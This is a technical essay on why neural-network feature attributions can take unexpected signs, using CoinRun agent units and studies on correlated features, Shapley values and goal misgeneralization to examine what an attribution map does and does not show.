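Frye and colleagues therefore proposed restricting the filled-in values to realistic combinations and using a learned generative model to supply them. This second model can also be wrong. Aas and colleagues assumed a normal distribution or a copula (a way of modelling dependence separately from the individual distributions). In the worked example, an error in the estimated dependence could easily reverse the sign. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.4, the estimated conditional value of $x_2$ is −0.2 instead of +0.2.

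Chen and colleagues describe interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data, and say the choice between them depends on the application. This seems right, because −1 and +0.8 are answers to different questions, but values that are true to the model also reflect its behaviour on inputs it will never receive. The model with the extra 20 shows that this behaviour can determine the sign.

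Readers often can't tell which comparison an attribution is based on. TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for models made of decision trees, can compute either interventional or roughly conditional attributions, and the two differ when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey also cite Sundararajan and Najmi, who found at least four definitions of a feature's "Shapley value" in the literature, which can give different results even on small examples. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study name the definition it uses.

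### Interactions between features

A feature can also change sign from one input to the next without any correlation in the data, because its effect depends on another feature. Let $a$ be the activation of a buzzsaw unit, and let $b$ measure how far the agent has already cleared the buzzsaw, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose that a buzzsaw ahead is a danger, while a buzzsaw that the agent has cleared is a sign of progress:

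$$F = 0.90 - 0.04\,a + 0.10\,ab.$$

The gradient with respect to $a$ is $-0.04 + 0.10\,b$, which is negative when $b$ is below 0.4 and positive when $b$ is above 0.4. The table shows the integrated gradients for $a = 1$ and a zero baseline.

| $b$ | Gradient for $a$ at the input | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
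| 1 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

The sign can change even if $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated. If they are independent, the data determine all the weights well, so the sign would still change after retraining on more data. If $b$ is 1 in a fifth of the images and 0 in the rest, the buzzsaw unit's average gradient is −0.02, but its share is positive in that fifth.

The middle row also shows that two methods can disagree about the sign. At $b = 0.6$ the gradient is positive but the unit's share is negative, because $b$ is still small along most of the path.

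Shapley values can also differ in sign from integrated gradients, even with the same baseline. Take $f = x_1x_2^2 - 0.4\,x_1$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of $1/3 - 0.4 \approx -0.07$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is +0.1, the average of its contributions when it is added first (−0.4) and second (+0.6). Integrated gradients moves both features together, so $x_2^2$ is small for most of the path. The Shapley calculation adds them one at a time, so $x_2^2$ is only ever 0 or 1.

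Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, path and treatment of absent features. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

One remedy is to give interactions their own attributions. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an extension of Shapley values to sets of features, can divide the output among single features and pairs. In the buzzsaw example with $a = b = 1$, it gives −0.04 to $a$, 0 to $b$, and +0.10 to the pair. The buzzsaw's attribution then has the expected sign, and the increase in value is attributed to the pair.

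Hilton and colleagues suspect that interactions are present in outlier frames. Interactions could also explain the odd pair in CoinRun if another detector changed the effect of one buzzsaw unit but not that of its neighbour.

### Shapley values for an agent's value estimates

An agent's data come from its own play, which matters as soon as a method fills in absent features from them. Beechey and colleagues address the problem by filling them in from the states that the agent's own policy visits. (A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, and its features are the separate quantities that the agent observes.)

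For an agent with policy $\pi$ and value function $\hat v$, they define the estimate in state $s$ with only the features in $S$ present as

$$v_s(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)\,\hat v(s').$$

Here $p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s'$, given that the features in $S$ have the same values as in $s$. This is the conditional definition with the agent's experience as the data. With no features present, $v_s(\emptyset)$ is the average value over all the states the agent visits.

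In the paper's example, a vehicle follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and says 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and says 2 miles. Each action has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination has a reward of 10, so the two states have values of 8 and 9, with an average of 8.5. At the first junction, either direction or distance alone is enough to identify the state and lower the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Whichever feature is added first contributes −0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets −0.25 when averaged over both orders. At the second junction, the estimate rises to 9 and each feature gets +0.25.

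The arrow does not directly affect how far the vehicle has to go. It receives a share of the attribution because, under this policy, the vehicle encounters a right-pointing sign only when it still has far to go. Suau and colleagues traced this kind of correlation to an agent's behavior.

We can apply the interventional definition to the same example. Here $d$ is the direction and $m$ is the distance, both coded as −1 at the first junction and +1 at the second. Any value function of the form $8.5 + \alpha d + \beta m$ gives the right values in both states if $\alpha + \beta = 0.5$. The table gives the shares at the first junction for three such functions.

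| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Conditional: direction | Conditional: distance | Interventional: direction | Interventional: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

In the last row, the interventional value for being 10 miles away is positive. This accurately describes the function, which would give a left-pointing sign a higher value at 10 miles (9.5) than at 2 miles (9). But the vehicle never meets a left-pointing sign at 10 miles, so nothing in its experience corrects the error. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional definition because changes in the output for impossible states are hard to interpret, but those changes are useful to someone looking for flaws in the value function.

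Under the conditional definition, a feature's contribution to the value estimate must also be positive in some states and negative in others, unless it is always zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the contribution averages zero over the states the policy visits. For any subset $S$, the average of $v_s(S)$ over those states is the overall average value, so adding a feature to $S$ doesn't change that average. In CoinRun, a buzzsaw unit that lowered the estimate when active would therefore have to raise it in some other images, most likely those where it is inactive. The actual maps use a zero baseline, so they give an inactive unit zero attribution.

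The shares also depend on the policy, because their sum in any state is the state's value minus the average value of the states visited. If the agent starts to spend more time in bad states, the average falls, and the sum for a state whose value hasn't changed can go from negative to positive.

A feature's attribution can also differ in sign between an agent's outputs. Beechey and colleagues apply Shapley values to a small version of Mastermind, in which the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code and loses a point for each wrong guess. Before the first guess, the empty row at the bottom of the board contributes positively to the probability of the agent's usual opening move, but negatively to the value estimate, because an empty board means the agent has no information about the code yet. It contributes nothing to the reward the agent goes on to earn, since all opening moves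 are equally good.

After guessing AA, the agent learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue lowers the value estimate, which is another unexpected sign. If no letter had been right, the code would have to be BB, but one correct letter leaves both AB and BA possible.

In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws. Every state then has the same value, so no feature contributes to the value estimate, even when the agent must block a winning move. The opponent's marks still affect the agent's reward, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. Likewise, a buzzsaw may strongly affect the CoinRun agent's next move but barely change its value estimate.

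Exact calculation is possible only in small problems, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. The largest example in Beechey and colleagues is a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with learned models. One model receives a state in which a special value marks the absent features, and learns to predict the value estimate of the full state. Many states share the same remaining features, so its best prediction is their average value, which is the conditional $v_s(S)$. Another model learns to predict the Shapley values themselves.

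If someone applied the conditional method to the CoinRun units, the opposite signs in the buzzsaw pair might well disappear. Suppose the two units respond to the same buzzsaw with a correlation of 0.9, and the later layers give them weights of −3 and +1. Under the assumptions of the earlier two-feature example, at an input of (1, 1), the interventional shares are −3 and +1, while the conditional shares are both negative, at −1.2 and −0.8.

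## Experiments on networks trained with correlated inputs

Correlation can give an attribution an unexpected sign through the weights a network learns, or through the way an attribution method replaces absent features. These two causes are hard to separate in a network trained on real data, because nobody knows the correct attributions. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, avoided this problem by training networks to imitate a function whose attributions they knew in advance.

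### A target with known attributions

The inputs are artificial maps that resemble maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from the usual temperature). To make them, Krell and colleagues took monthly records of these anomalies, reduced them to a grid of 18 by 32 cells and removed the land, which left 460 cells. They calculated the correlation between every pair of cells and drew the artificial maps from a normal distribution with the same correlations. Neighbouring cells tend to be similar, and some distant parts of the ocean also vary together.

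The target is a sum with one term per cell:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{460}(x_{460}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a randomly generated curve made of straight pieces. Since $C_i$ depends on cell $i$ alone, the correct attribution for that cell is $C_i(x_i)$ against a baseline of zero.

To strengthen the correlations, the researchers repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which describes a map where all cells are identical. This gave nine settings. By their formula, two cells with no correlation in the ocean data have a correlation of 0.10 in the first setting, 0.85 in the fifth, 0.94 in the sixth and 0.9996 in the ninth. (The mixing weakens negative correlations at first, so they checked that absolute correlations still rose overall.)

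Each setting had four training sets, of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps, with a tenth of each held back for validation. Ten networks were trained on each set, differing only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360. All were fully connected, with six hidden layers that narrow from 512 units to 16.

The two main attribution methods were gradient times input and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Integrated gradients, the method used for the CoinRun maps, was not among them, because it had performed almost identically to gradient times input in an earlier benchmark of the same kind. That benchmark also ruled out two methods that could not capture the sign of an attribution. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 evaluations per map, because with 5,000 or fewer its results changed when the researchers reran it on the same network and input.

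They scored each attribution map by its Pearson correlation with the correct attributions across the 460 cells. They also compared maps from different networks for the same input. Below, "agreement" means this correlation between two maps, to distinguish it from the correlation between inputs.

### More correlation, more spread

With 1,000 training maps, average agreement with the correct attributions did not fall as the inputs became more correlated, and at first it rose. Krell and colleagues suspect that strong correlations made the task easier by forcing the cells to have similar values.

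The spread widened gradually over the first few settings and then sharply at the sixth. From the sixth setting on, a typical map was closer to the correct attributions than in the weakly correlated settings, but more maps matched them poorly. Someone who trains a single network could therefore get either a close match or a poor one.

More data narrowed the spread. With a million training maps, agreement was close to perfect in all nine settings.

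Networks whose attributions agreed with each other also tended to agree with the correct attributions, and the relationship was roughly linear. Krell and colleagues therefore suggest comparing several trained networks when the correct attributions are unknown. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the attributions are correct, because networks can share a bias. For example, if a target uses only the first of two identical features, gradient descent from small starting weights will give both features about half the credit in every network.

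The attributions also became less concentrated as correlation increased, even with large training sets, whereas the CoinRun maps are sparse. The networks and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this experiment provides no evidence that correlation explains the sparsity.

### Did the networks differ, or did the methods fail?

A wide spread could mean that the ten networks had learned different functions, or that the attribution methods had become less accurate. Krell and colleagues looked for signs of reduced accuracy using two tests of faithfulness, which measure how well an attribution map matches its own network's behaviour.

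The first test replaced 50 random cells with zeros, measured how much the output changed, and repeated this 30 times. It then correlated the changes with the summed attributions of the replaced cells. The second test changed one cell at a time, using five values from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, and compared the average change in output with the size of the cell's attribution. As correlation between inputs increased, both scores rose slightly and then stayed about level, whereas they should have fallen if correlation made the attributions less faithful to the networks. Agreement with the correct attributions, however, became much more variable.

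For four of the ten networks, the researchers also grouped the cells into square blocks, from 2 by 2 up to 8 by 8. They calculated each block's attribution in two ways, by adding the KernelSHAP values of its cells and by running KernelSHAP with the whole block as one feature. Agreement with the correct attributions was substantially higher for 2 by 2 blocks than for single cells, and the gain tended to be larger where the inputs were more correlated. The two calculations gave nearly identical results.

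The gain from such small blocks suggests that the networks differed mostly in how they divided credit among neighbours, like the models in the coin-and-wall example, which divide the same total differently.

Krell and colleagues conclude that the spread came largely from differences in what the networks had learned. This is probably right, though the match between the two block calculations supports it less than it seems to. Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved. If cells interact only in pairs, a block's total is the same whether one adds up its cells' values or treats the block as a single feature. The calculations can differ only when three or more cells interact. For example, for $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the first two cells get 1/3 each, or 2/3 together, but a block containing both gets 1/2.

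The target has no interactions, so a network that approximates it well will pass this test however correlated the inputs are. But the match does rule out complicated interactions in the networks on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP relies on, which could have made the two calculations diverge.

In an earlier study of FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others found that the attributions depended heavily on how the inputs were grouped, and that different groupings could lead to opposite descriptions of what the model was doing. Results for single units and for blocks may therefore disagree in a convolutional network like the CoinRun agent's.

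The faithfulness tests are better evidence because they compare the maps with the network's actual output. But like the attribution methods, they replace cells without regard to their neighbours, so the steady scores show that the maps correctly describe how the networks respond to that kind of replacement. The CoinRun maps should also be judged by how well they describe this response.

### How far the result carries over to CoinRun

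In this benchmark, enough data can always reveal the correct split because the target is an exact, noise-free function of the 460 inputs. The CoinRun agent's outcome also depends on things outside the frame, and more data doesn't remove their effect. So the near-perfect maps after a million examples don't show that 2 billion timesteps would remove an odd sign from the CoinRun network.

Each of the nine settings also had its own randomly generated target, so some of the difference between settings may come from the target rather than the correlation. The spread grew in the same way under both attribution methods, but both were applied to the same networks, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the target.

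The benchmark also measured agreement between whole maps and did not count reversed signs. We can estimate how the two are related. If the shares in two maps are normally distributed around zero and have a correlation of $r$, the probability that a given cell has opposite signs in the two maps is

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

If the attributions in two maps are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $r$, the expected proportion of cells with opposite signs is 33% at $r = 0.5$, 14% at $r = 0.9$ and 4.5% at $r = 0.99$. Even at $r = 0.99$, about 21 of the 460 cells would have the wrong sign. Most of these would have small shares, which hardly affect a Pearson correlation. Real attributions needn't follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that two maps can agree closely overall and still contain many reversed signs.

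### Why no fixed ranking can suit every good model

Caraker and colleagues study the same problem theoretically. They argue that when some features are interchangeable, no single ranking of features by importance can be right for all equally good models.

Let $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as the average absolute size of its SHAP value over a dataset. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

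- It is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model one trains.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that features $j$ and $k$ are interchangeable, so that swapping them everywhere leaves the statistics of the data unchanged.
2. Take a model $f$ that relies more on $j$ than on $k$. Build a second model $f'$ that swaps the two inputs and then applies $f$. On average it makes exactly the same errors, but it relies more on $k$.
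3. A complete ranking has to put one of the features first. Say it is $j$.
4. A stable ranking also puts $j$ first for $f'$.
5. A ranking that is faithful to $f'$ has to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

The theorem was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This protects against logical errors, but it can't show how often real features are interchangeable.

These steps don't depend on correlation. Two independent features with equal effects are also interchangeable, and chance will decide which one a trained model relies on slightly more. Zero correlation therefore doesn't avoid the result when effects are equal, although Caraker and colleagues list it as a way to do so. Correlation matters because it lets the order change even when the effects differ. In one of their simulations with boosted trees, features with effects of 1.1 and 0.9 kept a fixed order at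 a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.99, the order was close to random even with effects of 1.5 and 0.5.

How quickly this happens is unclear because two tables in the preprint give conflicting results. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one lists a flip rate of 48% and the other lists zero.

The natural solution is to give up completeness and allow ties. According to Caraker and colleagues, Laberge and others had already studied consensus across sets of good models in 2023 and observed that the resulting rankings are inherently partial, leaving some pairs of features undecided.

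### How often rankings change in practice

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate was the share of models that ranked its two features in the less common order of importance. A dataset counted as unstable if any of its correlated pairs had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models.

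Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one correlated pair of features and 52 (68%) were unstable. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because a pair whose true flip rate is exactly 10% produces three or more dissenters only 32% of the time. (Elsewhere it puts this chance at about 60%, but its table gives that value for a true rate of 15%.) Chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true rate of 5% reaches three dissenters 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with ten independent pairs like that would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable. Datasets with many features usually have many pairs, so some of the jump from 35% to 93% may come from the counting rule. The survey is good evidence that unstable rankings are common, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

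Strong correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a set of Lending Club loan records, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age ranked higher in every model because it was about three times as important.

The preprint also includes an experiment on neural networks, which gives more direct evidence on whether the flips come from the networks or the methods. It uses a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Across 20 networks, 380 pairs (87%) had flip rates above 10%. The control consisted of 20 KernelSHAP runs on one network, each with a different random reference sample of 50 cases. In these runs, 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, and with samples of 200 cases, 18 were. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 40% across the networks and zero across the repeated runs.

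This matches what Krell and colleagues found in their synthetic data, but the control detects only random error. If KernelSHAP made the same error on a network in every run, the runs would agree and the control would miss the error.

Correlation cannot account for all 380 unstable pairs either. By Caraker and colleagues' figures, about 69% of the pairs in this dataset lie within groups of correlated features, so at least 79 of the unstable pairs lie outside them. In their general set-up, changing the seed also changes which cases are used for training and which are explained. When they kept both sets of cases fixed for boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

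### From order to sign

The importances in the theorem and the survey are never negative, so neither result says anything directly about signs.

A similar argument works for signs, but it needs a stronger assumption than the ranking argument. Suppose a good model gives two interchangeable features weights of 3 and −1. Swapping its inputs produces an equally good model with weights of −1 and 3, so no fixed assignment of signs is right for both models. This argument depends on finding a good model in which the two features have opposite signs, and the symmetry of the data doesn't guarantee that one exists. The ranking argument only requires a model to rely slightly more on one feature than the other, which nearly always happens.

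In a linear model we can calculate how good such a model could be. Let the best model have positive weights $w_1 > w_2$ on two standardized features with correlation $\rho$. Giving them other weights raises the mean squared error. The order of the weights can reverse only in models whose error exceeds the minimum by more than

$$\frac{(w_1 - w_2)^2(1-\rho)}{2},$$

and the second weight can become negative only in models whose error exceeds it by more than

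$$w_2^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

The table gives both thresholds at $\rho = 0.99$ for three pairs of weights that add up to 2, with two equal weights as the limiting case. The output variance is about 4 in each case.

| Best weights | Extra error before the order can reverse | Extra error before the second weight can turn negative |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.0199 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 0.0128 | 0.0008 |

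When the features are equally important, their order is arbitrary, but their signs are fairly stable. Both weights are positive in every model whose error exceeds the minimum by less than 0.0199 (about 0.5% of the output variance). When one feature matters much more than the other, the order is more stable, but the sign of the smaller weight can easily flip. For strongly correlated features, reversing the order and flipping the sign require the same increase in error when the first weight is about three times the second.

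A survey of unstable rankings can therefore overstate or understate how often signs change. In the CoinRun network, the units whose attributions are most likely to change sign would be those that contribute little and are strongly correlated with a unit that contributes a lot. Without the sizes of the two buzzsaw attributions, we cannot tell whether the unit with the positive attribution is one of these.

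### CoinRun agents trained on fewer levels

Hilton and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on CoinRun itself, varying the number of levels used to train the agent. They were testing whether diverse training leads to features that people can interpret, but the experiment also bears on correlation. If an agent sees the same 100 levels repeatedly, each background object always appears at the same distance from the coin, a coincidence that random levels break up.

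They trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged eight features of each agent, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The two judged how consistently a feature focused on the same objects and whether its attributions to the value function made sense. For example, an attribution to a background object did not make sense. The table averages over both agents and, in the last column, over both researchers as well.

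| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance wouldn't have distinguished those with sensible features from the rest. In another agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent advanced. Hilton and colleagues took this to mean that the agent had used irrelevant background objects to memorize how many timesteps remained.

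The researchers acknowledge that they were not completely blind, since a smooth value curve hints at a small number of levels, and that they introduced some selection bias by stopping the evaluation once the trend seemed clear. They describe the results as primarily illustrative. The judgments were also subjective. For one of the agents with 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The rise from 20% to 84% in features rated interpretable is still much larger than the typical disagreement between the two.

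The experiment is only indirect evidence about signs. The score combines two criteria, and neither specifically measures whether a sign was the expected one. Adding levels weakens correlations, but it also makes memorization harder and forces the agent to learn skills that work on new levels. Some correlations, like the one between coins and long walls, remain no matter how many levels are added.

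The odd buzzsaw pair appeared in an agent trained on freshly generated levels, so diverse training did not prevent it. Hilton and colleagues have published the weights of the agents trained on different numbers of levels. One could use these to count how often coins, enemies and buzzsaws receive an unexpected sign in each agent, and see whether the count falls as the levels become more varied.

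## What a reader may conclude from a sign

A reader who sees negative attribution on a buzzsaw might conclude that removing the buzzsaw would raise the value, that the agent treats buzzsaws as bad, that another agent trained the same way would also treat them as bad, or that they are bad in the game. The attribution map alone doesn't establish any of these, but experiments can check each one.

### Changing or removing a feature

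A feature can receive a positive attribution even when increasing it would not raise the output, contrary to what many people infer from the sign. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

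The theorem has two further conditions. Suppose a reader wants to know how the output responds when a feature moves within some range around its actual value. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond that range, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside it. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour the reader is asking about inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. When both conditions hold, any attribution can occur together with any behaviour inside the range in some model. In the worst case, a reader who knows only the attribution can do no better than guess at random whether the output rises or falls.

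For example, a single unit might have an activation of 2 and a baseline of zero. One value function rises by 0.07 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 0.02 as it goes from 1 to 2. Another rises by 0.03 and then by 0.02 over the same steps. The unit's attribution is +0.05 under both, but a slightly stronger activation would lower the first value and raise the second.

Switching the unit off lowers both values by 0.05, so the sign correctly indicates the direction of the change. This holds only because there is a single feature. With several features, as in the earlier example $a_1 - 1.5\,a_1a_2$, removing one with a positive share can raise the output.

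The theorem is about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often trained networks behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over a family of simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is $x = 1$. They conclude that the attribution and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of cases. Their stated conditions are not quite sufficient, because the calculation also requires baseline values that average about zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.9, the signs differ in less than 1% of cases. With a single baseline of zero, as in CoinRun, they differ in about 15% of cases for $n = 2$, approaching 34% as $n$ grows.

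Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and tested whether the attribution predicted which direction gave the higher output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

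Part of this failure comes from using an average as the baseline, which can reverse signs even in a linear model. One of the two baselines for integrated gradients was zero, which was each feature's average after rescaling. The other was each feature's minimum, which avoids this problem and generally did better, though it was still often near random guessing. The CoinRun baseline of zero is also a minimum, since no activation can fall below zero.

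Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. For a CoinRun unit, this means changing its activation, rerunning the later layers and recording the value, which takes little compute for one unit and one image. A guarantee takes more compute. They calculate that, for ten features and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, about 20,000 evaluations are needed for a 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%.

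The pooling layer complicates such queries. In a cell with activations of 3 and 4, $p = 5$. If the value falls by 0.01 for each unit of $p$, the shares are −0.018 and −0.032. Switching off the first unit lowers $p$ to 4 and raises the value by 0.01, while switching off the second lowers $p$ to 3 and raises it by 0.02. Both effects are smaller than the shares suggest because the other unit keeps the cell active. Switching off the whole cell raises the value by 0.05, which matches the sum of the shares in size, so cells are better targets for removal than single units.

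### From a map to an explanation of behaviour

Researchers drew conclusions about game-playing agents from attribution maps well before the CoinRun study. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output. They found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps, only three of which came with further experiments.

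Atrey and colleagues then tested several explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score with random numbers, or resetting it every few steps, made the agent play worse, while the highlighting stayed almost the same. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, not for confirming them.

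The Breakout result is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the map. An agent may have learned to use tunnels on only one side of the screen, and a faithful map would then highlight only those tunnels. Likewise, a buzzsaw's unexpected positive share may describe the network correctly even if the reader's explanation of it is wrong.

Hilton and colleagues went a step further a year later by editing the CoinRun network. Let $v$ be the list of channel weights that defines the buzzsaw pattern. They multiplied the weights of layer 3a, at every place in its 5 by 5 window, by

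$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes the part of the incoming activations that lies along $v$. Since the pattern is almost a single channel, this is nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

| Network and game | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% |
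| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 levels. The edits were well targeted, since removing one pattern hardly affected the other type of failure. But removing the buzzsaw pattern increased failures only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeated editing could raise this to only about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

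This is good evidence that the agent uses the buzzsaw channel to avoid buzzsaws, but it doesn't test the odd pair. The edit disconnects the channel at all 1,024 positions, so it would have much the same effect whether a few units had positive attributions or none did. The experiment also measures how the agent plays, which depends on the policy, whereas the map explains the value function.

An agent's policy may not follow its value function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents and then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. An agent acting on that value would have stayed there, but the agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases. So even if an object correctly receives a negative attribution for the value function, that doesn't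 show that the agent will avoid the object.

A negative sign also does not show that the buzzsaw is bad in the game. Testing that would require starting many games from the same state, with and without the buzzsaw, and comparing the results. If the agent fails in only about 0.5% of games, the test would need a large sample. With 10,000 games of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.1 percentage points. The result would apply only to that agent, since a buzzsaw is more dangerous to an agent that jumps badly.

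### What happens when the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result.

Success rates can hide the failure because agents often run into the coin by accident on their way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that cycled randomly between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin may have had a weak influence on the trained agents.

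Langosco and colleagues tested what the value function had learned by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The coin and the end of the level always appear together in training. This comparison separates them, so it can distinguish different ways of dividing credit between them.

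The table shows, in percentage points, what four splits predict for the coin and the long wall. Two of the splits (1 and 1, and 3 and −1) come from Hilton and colleagues, and the other two are added here.

| What the network learned | Coin and wall | Coin without wall | Wall without coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin, 1 for the wall | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for the coin, −1 for the wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |
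| 0 for the coin, 2 for the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 only if both are present | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the coin to the middle of the level would show which row applies. With weights of 3 and −1, the coin would raise the value by 3 points there, more than the coin and the wall do together. With equal weights, it would raise the value by only 1 point.

Langosco and colleagues' results are closest to the third row, with all the credit going to the wall or to something else at the end of the level. They did not find a wall with a negative weight. However, their agents had a different network and trained for 200 million timesteps rather than 2 billion, so we can't infer from this how Hilton and colleagues' network divided the credit.

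The earlier post by jbkjr and Langosco comes closer to comparing the two. They ran Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with moved coins and found that it also ignored the coins. They used Hilton and colleagues' tools to make value-function attributions on these levels. Coins generally no longer had positive attribution, and several of the patterns mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

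Hilton raised two objections to this analysis in a comment. CoinRun has two slightly different versions, and only the original shows the agent's velocity as gray squares in the corner. The network had trained on the original, but the modified levels came from the other version, so the coin's position was not the only change. The post also used the modified levels both to choose the patterns and to compute the attributions, so the coin detector might still have had some positive attribution, but too little for the factorization to select it.

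Hilton suggested choosing the patterns on normal levels and then computing their attributions on the modified ones. He also pointed out that a coin's attribution can fall because the detector responds less or because the later layers give its response less weight. Only the second would be evidence of how the later layers had split the credit. Recording the detector's activation alongside its attribution would distinguish the two.

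Training on more varied levels can resolve the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze with the cheese near the top right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

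### Would another agent agree?

Agents can behave alike even if their attributions have different signs. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from several random seeds, but the agents' attributions may still have differed.

A feature's sign in a single attribution map is weak evidence of its sign in another agent, particularly when the attribution is small and the feature is strongly correlated with others. The total attribution for a group of correlated features is usually safer to predict.

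### Adding up correlated features

Group attribution sums the attributions of a set of correlated features. For the coin and the wall, the sum is +2 with either pair of weights, and a reader could describe the group as "the end of the level". In the experiments by Krell and colleagues, adding up the shares within small blocks of neighbouring cells brought the maps closer to the correct attributions.

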